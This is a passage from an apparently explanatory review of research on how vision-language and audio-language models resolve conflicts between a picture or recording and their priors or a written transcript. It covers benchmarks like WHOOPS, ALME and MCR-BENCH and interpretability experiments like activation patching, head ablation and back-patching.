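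In one conflict, the picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and the model has to complete a statement about what is sitting there. A positive margin favours "eagle". The strength of the prior is the margin in favour of "parrot" without the picture.

Most of the experiments use the WHOOPS scenes, where the models followed the picture in 64 to 82% of conflicts. The seven models with published results for the other collections followed the picture in 96 to 98% of conflicts for altered colours, but in only 24 to 76% for ViLP. Most of the results below therefore come from pictures that the models usually follow.

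Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted a formula for the probability $P$ that a model follows the picture:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a\ln\tau-b\pi+c.$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the picture, which is 1 for a clean picture and $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for a blur of radius $\sigma$. The strength of the prior, compared with the average item, is $\pi$. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how much each one matters, and $c$ is a constant. (The fit also includes a small correction for noise.)

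For LLaVA-1.5, $a$ is 0.31 and $b$ is 0.22. The strongest blur has a radius of 8, so $\ln\tau$ is −4.17 and the log-odds fall by 1.29. If the model follows 73% of clean pictures, the formula predicts it will follow 43% of the blurred ones. With a prior 3 logits stronger than average, the prediction falls to 28%. The measured rate for the strongest blur was 36%, lower than the 43% predicted for an average prior, so the formula somewhat underestimates the effect of heavy blur.

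Both weights were reliably positive in all eleven models except Gemma 3, whose prior weight was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding an interaction between clarity and the prior hardly changed the predictions. In the seven models where this was easiest to test, the strongest blur lowered the share of answers that followed the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

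This resembles the additive rule for a picture and a passage of text, with the prior in place of the passage. But the formula predicts individual answers badly. On new items, it explains only 3 to 10% of the deviance, a measure of prediction error. Always predicting the average rate would explain 0%, and perfect predictions would explain 100%. Given one conflict in which the model followed the picture and one in which it followed the prior, the formula ranks them correctly 60 to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

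Barua and colleagues' additive rule did much better, but they had measured how far each picture moved the model on its own. Vankadaru and DuTell's formula describes a picture only by its amount of blur or noise, so it treats a large eagle in the foreground and a tiny one in the corner as equally clear. Its poor predictions show that the blur and the prior aren't enough to predict what a model will do with a particular picture, but they don't show that the models fail to weigh evidence.

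To test whether the prior affects the answer, Vankadaru and DuTell added a phrase before the statement that strengthened or weakened the model's expectation. In three LLaVA models, the answers moved in the predicted direction, but 1.7 to 3 times as far as the formula's prior weight implied. This may be partly because the added phrase sometimes names an answer, which makes the phrase itself evidence.

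### Editing the eagle

If the model's answer depends on the eagle, damaging the eagle should affect the answer more than damaging the sky. Vankadaru and DuTell used an image segmentation model to outline the contradicting object, which typically filled 10 to 11% of the picture. They removed the colour from the object, from everything else, or from an equal area elsewhere.

In LLaVA-1.5, removing colour from the object lowered the margin by 0.47 logits, compared with 0.09 for the rest of the image and 0.03 for the area of equal size. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, and changing the area of equal size never moved the margin by more than 0.13. In Gemma 3, removing colour from the rest of the image lowered the margin almost as much as removing it from the object, although blur and noise lowered it more when applied to the object.

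These changes are often too small to reverse an answer. Removing the object's colour reversed about 6 to 11% of the answers that had followed the picture, compared with about 0 to 2% when colour was removed from the area of equal size. LLaVA-NeXT's answer about the pirate was among those reversed. It followed the picture until the eagle lost its colour.

Vankadaru and DuTell predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would make models follow the picture more often, but it didn't in any of the nine models they tested. Shrinking the object to half its size lowered the margin by 0.60 to 1.08 logits in four models, and enlarging it by half lowered the margin slightly in the three LLaVA models.

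Cropping the picture to the object also made eight of the nine models follow the picture less often, whereas isolating the target more than doubled accuracy in the tests on altered animals and logos. The crop corrected 13 to 29% of the answers that had followed the prior, but it also lost 7 to 19% of the answers that had followed the picture, which were far more numerous. The same rates would have produced a gain on pictures that models nearly always get wrong.

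Restoring damaged detail was much more effective than enhancing a clean picture. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the whole picture, then restored the original pixels in one region at a time. The first and last columns of figures give the percentage of answers that followed the picture, and the middle three give the change from the blurred version in percentage points.

| Model | All blurred | Object restored | Equal area restored | All but the object restored | Original |
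|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37.7 | +35.2 | +5.5 | +23.8 | 78.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 37.5 | +34.9 | −0.4 | +31.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 51.9 | +21.3 | −2.1 | +15.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.1 | +14.8 | −0.3 | +9.4 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.8 | +12.1 | −1.7 | +4.4 | 85.7 |

Restoring the object gained 10 to 35 points across all nine models. Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that the object's pixels account for most of the picture's contribution. The object is the most valuable tenth of the picture, but the surroundings also matter, since in InstructBLIP restoring everything except the object gained almost as much as restoring the object. A clear pirate and a clear ship may help a model identify a blurry bird, or they may just make the picture look less damaged.

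### When the picture reaches the answer

To find out when the evidence reaches the answer position, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each picture in colour and again in grey. They copied activations from the grey run into the colour run, an eighth of the network's layers at a time, either at the positions that hold the picture or at the answer position. Suppose the margin is 2.0 in colour and 1.0 in grey. If copying the grey activations into one place lowers the colour run's margin to 1.2, the copy reproduces 80% of the effect of removing the colour, so the colour evidence must have been passing through that place.

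Each cell below gives the percentage of the effect reproduced at the picture's positions, then at the answer position. (For Llama-3.2, the first figure comes from the separate picture vectors that its layers look up.)

| Part of the network | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Fuyu |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eighth | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 |
| Second | 83 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 1 |
| Third | 70 / 4 | 99 / 1 | 97 / 1 |
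| Fourth | 62 / 19 | 92 / 11 | 96 / 2 |
| Fifth | 49 / 42 | 79 / 32 | 95 / 4 |
| Sixth | 36 / 57 | 45 / 71 | 91 / 22 |
| Seventh | 25 / 73 | 18 / 88 | 62 / 67 |
| Last eighth | 9 / 98 | 7 / 98 | 13 / 100 |

The two figures have to cross somewhere, because all the evidence starts in the picture and the model produces its answer from the last position. In the experiment, they crossed 53% of the way through Llama-3.2, 58% through LLaVA-1.5 and 74% through Fuyu, with the other eight models in between. In a larger version of InstructBLIP, they crossed at 45%, so the crossing doesn't always fall in the second half of the network.

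The crossing depth also depends on which run supplies the copied activations. Using a blurred copy instead of a grey one moved the crossing 1 to 9 points earlier, while using a different picture that fits the prior moved it 4 to 19 points later. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that information about shape may arrive slightly before information about colour, but they didn't test this. The crossing is better thought of as a region of the network than as a precise decision point.

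Models also differ in the route the evidence takes. When the copied activations came from the different picture, up to 60% of the effect passed through the words of the question in Gemma 3, 23% in LLaVA-1.5 and 4% in Fuyu. The path Zhang and colleagues traced in the LLaVA family, from the picture through the question's words to the answer, therefore matters much less in some other models.

These results suggest another interpretation of the blue strawberry. Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for provisional answers only at the last position, where little information from the picture arrives before the middle of the network. An early provisional answer of "red" may appear because the information about the colour hasn't reached that position yet, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has considered the blue strawberry and preferred its prior.

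Once the provisional answer appears, it begins to predict the final one. Vankadaru and DuTell took the activations at the answer position 62.5% of the way through each network and measured how far they favoured "eagle" over "parrot". This readout requires no training. Given one conflict in which the model would follow the picture and another in which it would follow the prior, the readout scored the first higher 80 to 83% of the time in the three LLaVA models. In Qwen2.5-VL and Fuyu, where the crossing comes later, it did so only 58% and 54% of the time. On most models the readout predicted the answer better than the strength of the prior alone did, so it could serve as an early warning in some systems.

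### Removing and amplifying twenty heads

Vankadaru and DuTell next looked for the heads that write the picture's evidence into the answer. They used half of the conflicts to choose the 20 heads in each model that contributed most to the answer the picture supported. On the other half, they ablated those heads at the answer position.

In seven of the eight architectures, ablating these heads reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads from the same layers. The heads contribute, but at least three quarters of the answers were not reversed. The estimate can also depend heavily on the method. In LLaVA-1.5, the ablation reversed 10.5% of the answers in the main experiment but only 1.3% in another run with different methods for choosing the heads and scoring the answers.

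Gemma 3 was the exception. Ten of its 20 selected heads were in the first layer, before any evidence had reached the answer, and removing all 20 reversed only 1.8% of answers. Choosing heads by the estimated effect of removing them raised this to 7.4%. Ortu and colleagues had shifted the same model's answers much further, but they changed 40 heads at once, strengthening those that favoured the prior and weakening those that favoured the picture.

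Vankadaru and DuTell then amplified the heads by tripling how far each one's output differed from its average. In nine models, this corrected 12 to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior on the WHOOPS scenes. Each model had only 31 to 72 such answers, so the lower percentages represent just a few pictures. In Idefics2, it corrected four of 31, and amplifying one of the random sets of heads corrected just as many.

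On ViLP, amplifying the heads also introduced errors in 3 to 12% of the answers that had correctly followed the picture, and in four of the nine models it corrected no more errors than amplifying random heads did. Vankadaru and DuTell tried amplifying the heads only when the mid-depth readout favoured the prior. By the test they had set in advance, this improved only Fuyu, which followed the picture 3 points more often on WHOOPS and 6 points more often on ViLP.

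### Why removing is easier than restoring

The picture's influence was also easier to remove than the prior's in other ways. Vankadaru and DuTell took the activations at the picture's positions in the three LLaVA models and removed the 256 dimensions, out of 4,096, that varied most between conflicts. This reversed 34 to 42% of the answers that had followed the picture but only 3 to 5% of those that had followed the prior.

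Some of this asymmetry follows from how the conflicts were chosen. They include only items where the model favours the prior's answer without a picture, so removing enough of the picture's influence should make the model fall back on "parrot". Adding more of the picture's influence may not produce "eagle", because it has to outweigh the prior.

When a model followed its prior, the margin typically favoured the prior by 1.8 to 4.2 logits. Tripling the output of the 20 heads changed the average margin on these items by between −0.4 and +1.3 logits, which is enough to reverse some close cases but not a typical one. Amplification also only multiplies what the heads already carry, so it can't help much when they carry little evidence from the picture or the wrong evidence.

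A model's internals can still be changed to favour the picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry when they steered with the difference between two questions, although their pictures were simpler and their models could usually identify the altered colours anyway. Pan and colleagues also had much more success with conflicts between text and pictures when they forced 30 heads to attend almost entirely to the picture. How far a model can be pushed toward the picture depends on the method and the pictures, and none of these experiments shows that such a push is safe to leave on all the time.

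Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that preprocessing the picture is unlikely to fix the problem and that a fix will probably have to act inside the model. Their results support this only for clean WHOOPS pictures, where every enhancement failed. Recovering lost detail could still help a great deal when a picture is foggy or low-resolution.

### Pictures that agree with the prior

A network could have a special mechanism for conflicts, or it could process surprising pictures the same way as ordinary ones. To find out which, Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the experiments on WHOOPS pictures that showed the answer the model already expected without seeing them.

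In nine models, the crossing depth for these pictures was within 6 points of the depth for conflicts. Only 19 to 51 pictures per model were usable, so the estimates are rough, especially for Llama-3.2 and Emu3. Removing the 20 heads, which was tested in eight models, lowered the margin by 0.42 to 1.58 logits, compared with 0.71 to 2.01 on conflicts. These results suggest that models mostly use the same pathway whether or not a picture contradicts the prior.

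Ortu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their picture-favouring heads are specific to conflicts. They weakened those heads' attention to the picture and tested the models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. Accuracy didn't change, although removing the picture entirely reduced it to chance.

The two results are compatible if the heads contribute to answers about ordinary pictures but aren't essential to them. Accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero, and the margin may be large for a familiar picture. In LLaVA-1.5, removing the heads lowered the margin by 0.65 logits when the picture agreed with the prior, but reversed only 4% of the answers. An effect like this could easily go undetected in POPE accuracy. The claim that the heads work only during conflicts is therefore the weaker of the two, though measuring the margins on POPE would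 test it more directly.

### Natural photographs and frontier models

WHOOPS scenes are synthetic and deliberately absurd. Vankadaru and DuTell also tested the three LLaVA models on NaturalBench, which pairs each yes-or-no question with two real photographs, one for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no. The answer a model gives without a picture is therefore right for one photograph and wrong for the other. The models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the photograph contradicted that answer.

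The mid-depth readout still worked on these photographs. After a correction for each model's general tendency toward "yes" or "no", it ranked a pair of answers correctly 88 to 98% of the time. But the object mattered less than before, since removing its colour moved the margin about as much as removing the colour from everything else. On NaturalBench the prior is mostly a tendency to answer "yes" or "no", and many of the questions concern more than one object, so there is often no single unexpected object like the eagle.

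The attempted corrections didn't carry over either. Steering the models' attention changed accuracy on the contradicting photographs by at most 0.7 points. Adding a direction based on the answer the model gave without a picture raised accuracy by 3 to 14 points when the photograph contradicted that answer but lowered it by 3 to 12 points when the photograph agreed, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

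For three frontier models, Vankadaru and DuTell could measure only the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the picture on WHOOPS conflicts. The last two columns cover smaller sets of 41 to 58 pictures, cropped either to the contradicting object or to an equal area elsewhere.

| Model | Original | Strongest blur | Strongest noise | Cropped to the object | Cropped elsewhere |
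|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 83 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0 | 84.2 | 87.9 | 91 | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 90 | 51 |

These models followed the original pictures more often than any of the eleven open models did. The comparison slightly favors them because their answers were free-form, and Vankadaru and DuTell dropped the 10 to 12% that matched neither expected answer. WHOOPS has also been public since 2023, so some of its pictures may have been in the training data.

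All three models relied less on the picture when it was degraded, as the open models did. The effect of the prior was less certain. The APIs for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't provide usable log-odds, so Vankadaru and DuTell substituted the average prior of the open models. The resulting weight was clearly positive only for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini's API did provide probabilities, and using the model's own prior gave a weight close to zero (−0.05). This test therefore gives little evidence that Gemini is more likely to ignore a picture when its expectation is stronger.

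### Nineteen tests specified in advance

Vankadaru and DuTell set the criteria for 19 tests before running them, ten in their original plan and nine during the study. Two tests succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven had mixed results and three could not be completed. One success was that the crossing falls in the same part of the three LLaVA models with and without a conflict. The other concerned the 256 dimensions at the picture's positions, and they added its criterion after seeing the results for three of the models.

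Two simple explanations failed. The strength of a colour prior correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.18) with counts from two public text collections, so word counts there are a poor predictor of what a model will expect, though the models' own training data may give different counts. The heads that carried a fact stated in text overlapped too little with the heads that carried the picture's evidence to count as a single shared mechanism.

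Vankadaru and DuTell also checked whether the LLaVA models store the prior separately at the answer position. They found 256 dimensions whose removal reversed 21 to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior and only 4 to 6% of those that had followed the picture. But removing dimensions chosen from runs with a picture reversed almost as many of the answers that had followed the prior, 19 to 25%. At the answer position, "eagle" and "parrot" seem to share much of the same space, so an experimenter can't simply remove the expectation without affecting the observation.

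## A spoken sentence against a written transcript

A picture of an eagle and the word "eagle" are very different inputs, so it is hard to tell whether a model neglects pictures or just gets less information from them. Speech allows a cleaner comparison because a transcript keeps the words of a recording and removes the sound. An experimenter can replace the recording with its transcript and check whether the model treats the same sentence differently.

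*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) introduces ALME, a benchmark of 57,602 items in eight languages. Each item pairs a recorded sentence of up to eight seconds with a transcript that contains one error. The error changes a number, an adjective or a time expression, or adds or removes "not". In one item, the speaker mentions "his three daughters", the transcript reads "his two daughters", and the model has to choose between the two numbers. The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from what it hears, so each question has a right answer.

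The text dominance ratio is the share of valid answers that follow the transcript:

$$\text{TDR}=\frac{\text{answers that follow the text}}{\text{answers that follow the text}+\text{answers that follow the audio}}.$$

A model that always followed the instruction would score 0%. In the control, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o received transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper instead of the recordings. The altered transcript and the advice about which source to trust stayed the same.

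| Model | Accuracy from the recording alone | TDR, recording against altered transcript | TDR, true transcript against altered transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 82.2% | 48.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | Not tested |

The control rules out the simplest explanations for the behavior of Gemini and GPT-4o, because both can follow an instruction to prefer one source and neither accepts an altered sentence just because it is in the prompt. GPT-4o does slightly better than Gemini when both sources are written but clearly worse when one is spoken.

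The comparison slightly favours the control, because Billa used only the 53,747 recordings in which Whisper got the key word right. But even if Gemini had followed the text on every excluded item, its ratio on the rest would still be about 10.6%.

A harder objection is that the recording may provide weaker evidence than its transcript. Accuracy on a two-option question shows how often Gemini leans toward the right word, but not how strongly. If the recording gave odds of 10 to 1 for "three" and the transcript gave 100 to 1 for "two", the additive rule that Barua and colleagues tested would favour "two". Whisper's transcript also doesn't show any doubt about the audio, since it reads "three" even when the speaker mumbled. Billa prefers the explanation that models can reason about text more easily than about sound when the two conflict. Gemini's higher accuracy from the recordings than from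 Whisper's transcripts (97.2% against 93.9%) supports this explanation. Log-odds from each recording alone would be a better test.

### Languages and missing words

The ratio was higher in Chinese than in English for Gemini (31.8% vs. 8.1%) and GPT-4o (42.8% vs. 11.3%), but lower for Qwen2-Audio (56.2% vs. 69.2%). Poor comprehension doesn't explain Gemini's gap, because its accuracy from the recording alone was almost the same in both languages (97.7% in English and 96.2% in Chinese).

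Some of the difference could come from faulty items. One native speaker per language checked 40 items each in English, Japanese and Portuguese and judged 90 to 97.5% valid, but the Chinese and Arabic items had no such check. However, badly written questions would probably also have raised the ratio with two transcripts, which stayed below 2% in every language.

All four models followed the text most often when the altered transcript added "not". Gemini's ratio was 29.2% for these items and 11.6% for adjectives. To reject the added word, a model has to be confident that the speaker didn't say it, which may be harder than recognising a word that the speaker did say.

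### Distrusting the transcript

Billa then varied the prompt for Gemini on the English and Japanese items.

| Prompt | TDR |
|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors; answer from what you hear | 19.0% |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
| Completely ignore the transcript | 7.9% |
| First transcribe what you hear, then answer from that | 33.0% |

Billa concludes that lowering the model's trust in the text works better than directing its attention to the sound. But the model could answer correctly in the second row without using the recording. Every altered transcript is wrong about exactly what the question asks, and there are only two options, so a model that believes the warning can pick the one the transcript doesn't support. Giving the same warning with a correct transcript would show whether Gemini does this. A warning may also change only how the model follows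 instructions, not what it believes the speaker said.

The rise to 33% is surprising, because transcribing the spoken sentence should leave Gemini with the easy case, a conflict between two transcripts. But the benchmark's reply format puts the answer before the explanation, so Gemini may not have written its transcription before answering.

### Training the adapter or the language model

Ultravox has an adapter that converts the output of its audio encoder into vectors for the language model. Billa trained the adapter in one version and the language model in another, using a mixture of conflicting and matching items, then tested both versions on types of alteration absent from the training data.

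| Version of Ultravox | TDR | Accuracy, recording alone | Accuracy, recording and correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Trained adapter | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Trained language model | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Billa takes this as evidence that the preference for text comes from the language model and not from how the system encodes sound. That conclusion is hard to accept given the second column of figures. Guessing would score about 50%, so both trained versions had almost lost the ability to answer from a recording alone. The version with the trained adapter may follow the text more because it can no longer get much information from the sound.

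The version with the trained language model is stranger, since it follows recordings over transcripts even though it can barely use recordings on their own. It may have learned a shortcut, which is to reject the transcript's option whenever the prompt warns about errors, because the benchmark's standard prompts include that warning only with conflicting transcripts. But a pure shortcut should work in any language, and this training lowered the ratio much less in Chinese (from 56.9% to 49.8%) than in English (from 37.4% to 7.6%).

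### Separate circuits for text and sound

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, studied the internals of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They synthesized speech for both versions of each ALME sentence, so either version could be the spoken one. Their prompt didn't say which source to trust, so an even split between the two indicates balance, not accuracy. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last and about half the time when the recording came last. Ultravox followed the text more often than the recording in either order.

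Cho and colleagues then searched for a circuit for each source, meaning a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that is mostly sufficient to produce the answer. They gave the model a single source and estimated how much each component contributed to the answer. They kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of the rest with those from a run with the opposite fact. Each circuit was the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. The circuits contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

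Qwen2-Audio's text and audio circuits had almost no components in common at the positions that hold the sentence. They overlapped heavily at the question and answer positions, where one could replace the other with little loss. The activations for spoken and written words also became more alike in deeper layers. Ultravox's circuits already overlapped substantially at the sentence positions, so the pattern of separate circuits that converge late describes Qwen2-Audio better than Ultravox.

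The next experiment ablated each circuit during a conflict. The figures below are the share of answers that followed the recording.

| Model and altered element | Unchanged | Text circuit ablated | Audio circuit ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, adjective | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-Audio, negation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio, number | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
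| Ultravox, adjective | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Ultravox, number | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses audio information but doesn't erase it.

### Suppressed, erased or outweighed

There were only two options, so every answer that stopped following the text had to follow the recording. A model damaged enough to guess at random would therefore score 0.5, which could explain some of the results in the last column. Guessing can't explain 0.82 or 0.95, so the recordings must have influenced those answers.

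The results do not establish that the text suppresses the recording. Suppose the recording adds 2 to the log-odds of the model following the recording, and the text subtracts 3. The margin is −1, so the model follows the text. Without the text's contribution the margin would be 2, and without the recording's contribution it would be −3. This reproduces the main pattern in the table, even though neither source weakens the other. Demonstrating suppression would require showing that the recording contributes less when the text is present.

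The rise to 0.82 doesn't rule out erasure either, because if the text circuit had been erasing the audio information, ablating that circuit would have stopped the erasure. The third column of figures is better evidence against erasure. Ablating the audio circuit usually made the model follow the recording even less, so the recording was still affecting some answers while the text circuit was intact. Qwen2-Audio's results for negation are an exception.

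In these language models, each position can draw only on earlier ones. If the recording comes before the transcript, the transcript can't change the activations at the recording's positions, so it can't erase the information there. Later positions may still fail to retrieve or use that information.

### Sending late activations back

Cho and colleagues tried to strengthen the recording's influence with back-patching. They ran the model once, saved the activations at the recording's positions in a late layer, and wrote them into the same positions in an earlier layer during a second run. This gives later positions a more fully processed version of the sound from that earlier layer onward.

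On average, back-patching raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 0.35 to 0.46. The gain is modest and moves toward 0.5, the score that guessing would produce. Two results suggest that back-patching did more than damage the models and leave them guessing. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy barely changed when the recording and the transcript agreed, and Qwen3-Omni, a newer model, rose from about 0.48 to 0.64 on the English items, which is higher than guessing would have taken it.

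However, the method is fragile. Cho and colleagues chose the best layers separately for each model, language and type of alteration. With one fixed pair of layers for Qwen2-Audio, the average gain fell to 0.06, and in English the model followed the recordings slightly less than before. With natural voices, Ultravox's gain was only 0.02.

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, rebuilt the English task with a different speech synthesiser and used the published layers for Qwen2-Audio. Back-patching corrected 14 of 300 answers and made 12 others wrong. The researchers attribute the failure to sensitivity to the set-up and don't present it as a refutation. A repair that depends on the choice of synthesiser still isn't ready for practical use.

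### Misleading descriptions of a sound

A written description can also contradict sounds that aren't speech, and models then follow the text even more than when a transcript contradicts spoken words. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCR-BENCH, a set of 3,000 samples with questions about everyday sounds, vocal sounds such as coughs and sighs, and emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. GPT-4o wrote accurate and misleading descriptions of the audio, and the prompt included a warning that a description could be inaccurate or irrelevant.

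Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 87.5% of the questions about everyday sounds when it had no description and 1.5% when it had a misleading one. Audio-Flamingo2 held up best, falling from 68.0% to 35.3%. On questions about emotions, six of the seven models scored at most 0.1% with a misleading description. Wang, Deng and colleagues examined the probabilities of two models and found them about as confident with misleading descriptions as with accurate ones.

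A classifier trained on Qwen2-Audio's last layer told accurate descriptions from misleading ones with 98% accuracy. Wang, Deng and colleagues infer that the model internally recognises the inconsistency. This resembles the mismatch signal that Hua and colleagues found for pictures and captions, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-4o may have worded its false statements differently from its true ones, and the classifier may have detected that difference instead, so it should also have been tested on runs without sound.

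When everyday sounds came with misleading descriptions, telling Qwen2-Audio that it tends to trust text too much raised its accuracy only from 1.5% to 6.9%. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples in which text and audio conflicted raised this to 42.1%, but lowered its accuracy with correct descriptions from 100% to 90.9%. On vocal sounds, which weren't in the training data, accuracy with misleading descriptions rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

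In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on conflicts from MCR-BENCH and the English part of ALME, running each conflict with and without the misleading text. In one example, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds, but the text states that the sound is not constant. In 64.1% of the conflicts, the model scored the recording's answer higher without the text and the text's answer higher with it.

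These results include newer models than Billa tested. On the ALME items, Qwen3-Omni followed the text 75% of the time, Voxtral 72% and Kimi-Audio 61.5%, although each answered at least 92.5% correctly from the audio alone. Cho and colleagues had found that Qwen3-Omni followed the text and the audio about equally often on sentences from the same benchmark, so how often a model follows the text depends heavily on the prompt and the voices.

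Gao and colleagues also tested whether the information from the recording survives when the text is present. In Qwen2-Audio's late layers, a linear probe could identify the vocal sound with about 90% accuracy, whether or not the misleading text was present. But a probe trained on the runs without text scored only 8.7% on the runs with it. Guessing among the six sounds would score about 17%, so this probe was probably picking up the text's label. The model still encoded the sound's identity, but no longer in the form that normally leads to its answer. This is much better evidence against erasure than the ablations, although a probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

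Copying activations at the answer position from the run without the misleading text into the run with it restored the recording's answer in 81% of the cases selected for this test. This is less informative than it may seem, because activations near the end of the network already nearly determine the answer. Copying activations at the recording's positions restored none, as expected, because the recording comes first in the prompt and its activations are the same in both runs. Comparing layers is more informative, and suggests that around the middle of the network the text's influence sits mostly in the words between the text and the answer. Replacing the activations at the misleading text's positions corrected every answer at the start of the network but none at layer 16. Replacing those at the answer position corrected 7% of answers at layer 16 and all of them at layer 29.

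The two runs also suggest a practical correction. If $M_A$ is the margin in favour of the recording's answer without the text and $M_J$ is the margin with it, Gao and colleagues move the margin part of the way back:

$$M=M_J+\alpha(M_A-M_J).$$

With $M_A=3$, $M_J=-1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the corrected margin is 1 and the model follows the recording. The rule reduces $\alpha$ when the model is unsure of the sound and makes no change when the two runs agree. It also works for pictures, raising the accuracy of a small Qwen3-VL model from 43.0% to 83.5% on the MC² conflicts between pictures and text. The rule assumes that the sound or picture deserves more trust than the text, so it would do harm if a confident model had misheard and the text was right.

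### Tone of voice against wording

Someone can say "It's eleven o'clock" angrily, fearfully or happily, and the transcript is the same each time. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used such sentences in LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 questions about emotion. The benchmark also has sentences whose wording matches the tone, sarcastic remarks whose wording contradicts it, and sounds without words, such as laughter.

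Gemini 2.5 Pro named the emotion correctly in 34.9% of recordings of the neutral sentences, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding the transcript raised its accuracy to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%, even though the transcript's words expressed no emotion. On the sarcastic remarks, the best score with both recording and transcript was 42.6%, barely above the 39.0% from always choosing the most common emotion.

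Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the words than on how they are spoken. The low scores suggest a different problem from the one in ALME, where models could answer nearly all the questions from the recording alone. If a model can't recognise anger in a voice, it has no answer from the audio that the text could override. People are much better at using tone. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* cites studies in which listeners couldn't fully ignore either the words or the voice, and the voice often had more influence.

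Banerjee and colleagues separated the two problems by tracing only the features that a model could identify from sound alone. In one type of conflict, the voice is a woman's but the text describes the speaker as a man. A probe recovered the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder with 100% accuracy, and the information still reached the language model. Yet the model followed the text in about 95% of these conflicts.

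They then blocked attention to the false claim. Blocking it only from the answer position raised accuracy on gender from 6.7% to 8.3%, while blocking it from every position after the claim raised accuracy to 71.7%. Like the results from Gao and colleagues, this suggests that the claim reaches the answer through the words in between. The stronger block also lowered accuracy from 100% to 80% when the text and voice agreed.

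A milder version, applied only in the middle layers while the model wrote a free answer, reduced the share of answers that repeated the false gender from 100% to 43% without that drawback. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice tests may miss such repairs. However, the stronger block worked in a closed-choice test, so which positions are blocked seems to matter more than the test format. Each free-answer test also had only a few dozen items.

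Qwen2-Audio may be unusually poor at judging how a sentence is spoken. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that its judgements of tone were 97.7% driven by the content of the sentence, compared with 27.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The measure exaggerates both percentages, but the gap between the models remained after a correction. Much of the research on the internals of audio models uses Qwen2-Audio, so the findings may not apply to models that judge tone better.

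### Newer speech systems

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested four commercial voice systems: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni. When a distressed voice said that everything was fine, the systems acted on the words, although human listeners could hear the distress in the same recordings. Only Qwen3.5 Omni Flash is reported to have misjudged the delivery even when asked about it directly. The other three may therefore have registered the distress without it affecting what they did, which is closer to a split belief than the failures in LISTEN are.

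Newer models do respond to tone when asked about it. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) reversed some of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's judgements about sarcasm by altering the pitch and pauses in recordings. The model seems to rely partly on a stereotype of how sarcasm sounds, so it can respond to the voice and still misjudge what the speaker means. In *When Text Misleads* (2026), adding speech helped several models handle misleading transcripts but made the same models less accurate when the transcript was right.

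Models can also favour words over other sounds when the words are only spoken. Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026), in *One Waveform, Two Stories*, mixed spoken claims with background sounds in a single recording, such as a voice that mentions a siren while a dog barks. Five open models were 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points less accurate at identifying the background sound when the claim contradicted it than when the two were compatible. The models also made errors about the order of two sounds when the false claim came after both had finished, so the voice could not have caused those errors by drowning out the sounds.

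Both sources are audio, so a preference for written text over audio can't explain these errors. Language seems to have an advantage whether it is written or spoken, and ALME shows a further advantage for writing when both sources are language. Telling the models to answer from the background sounds had mixed effects. In some cases they repeated the spoken claim less often but identified the sound no better, giving other wrong answers instead.

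## Sound, picture and text in conflict at the same time

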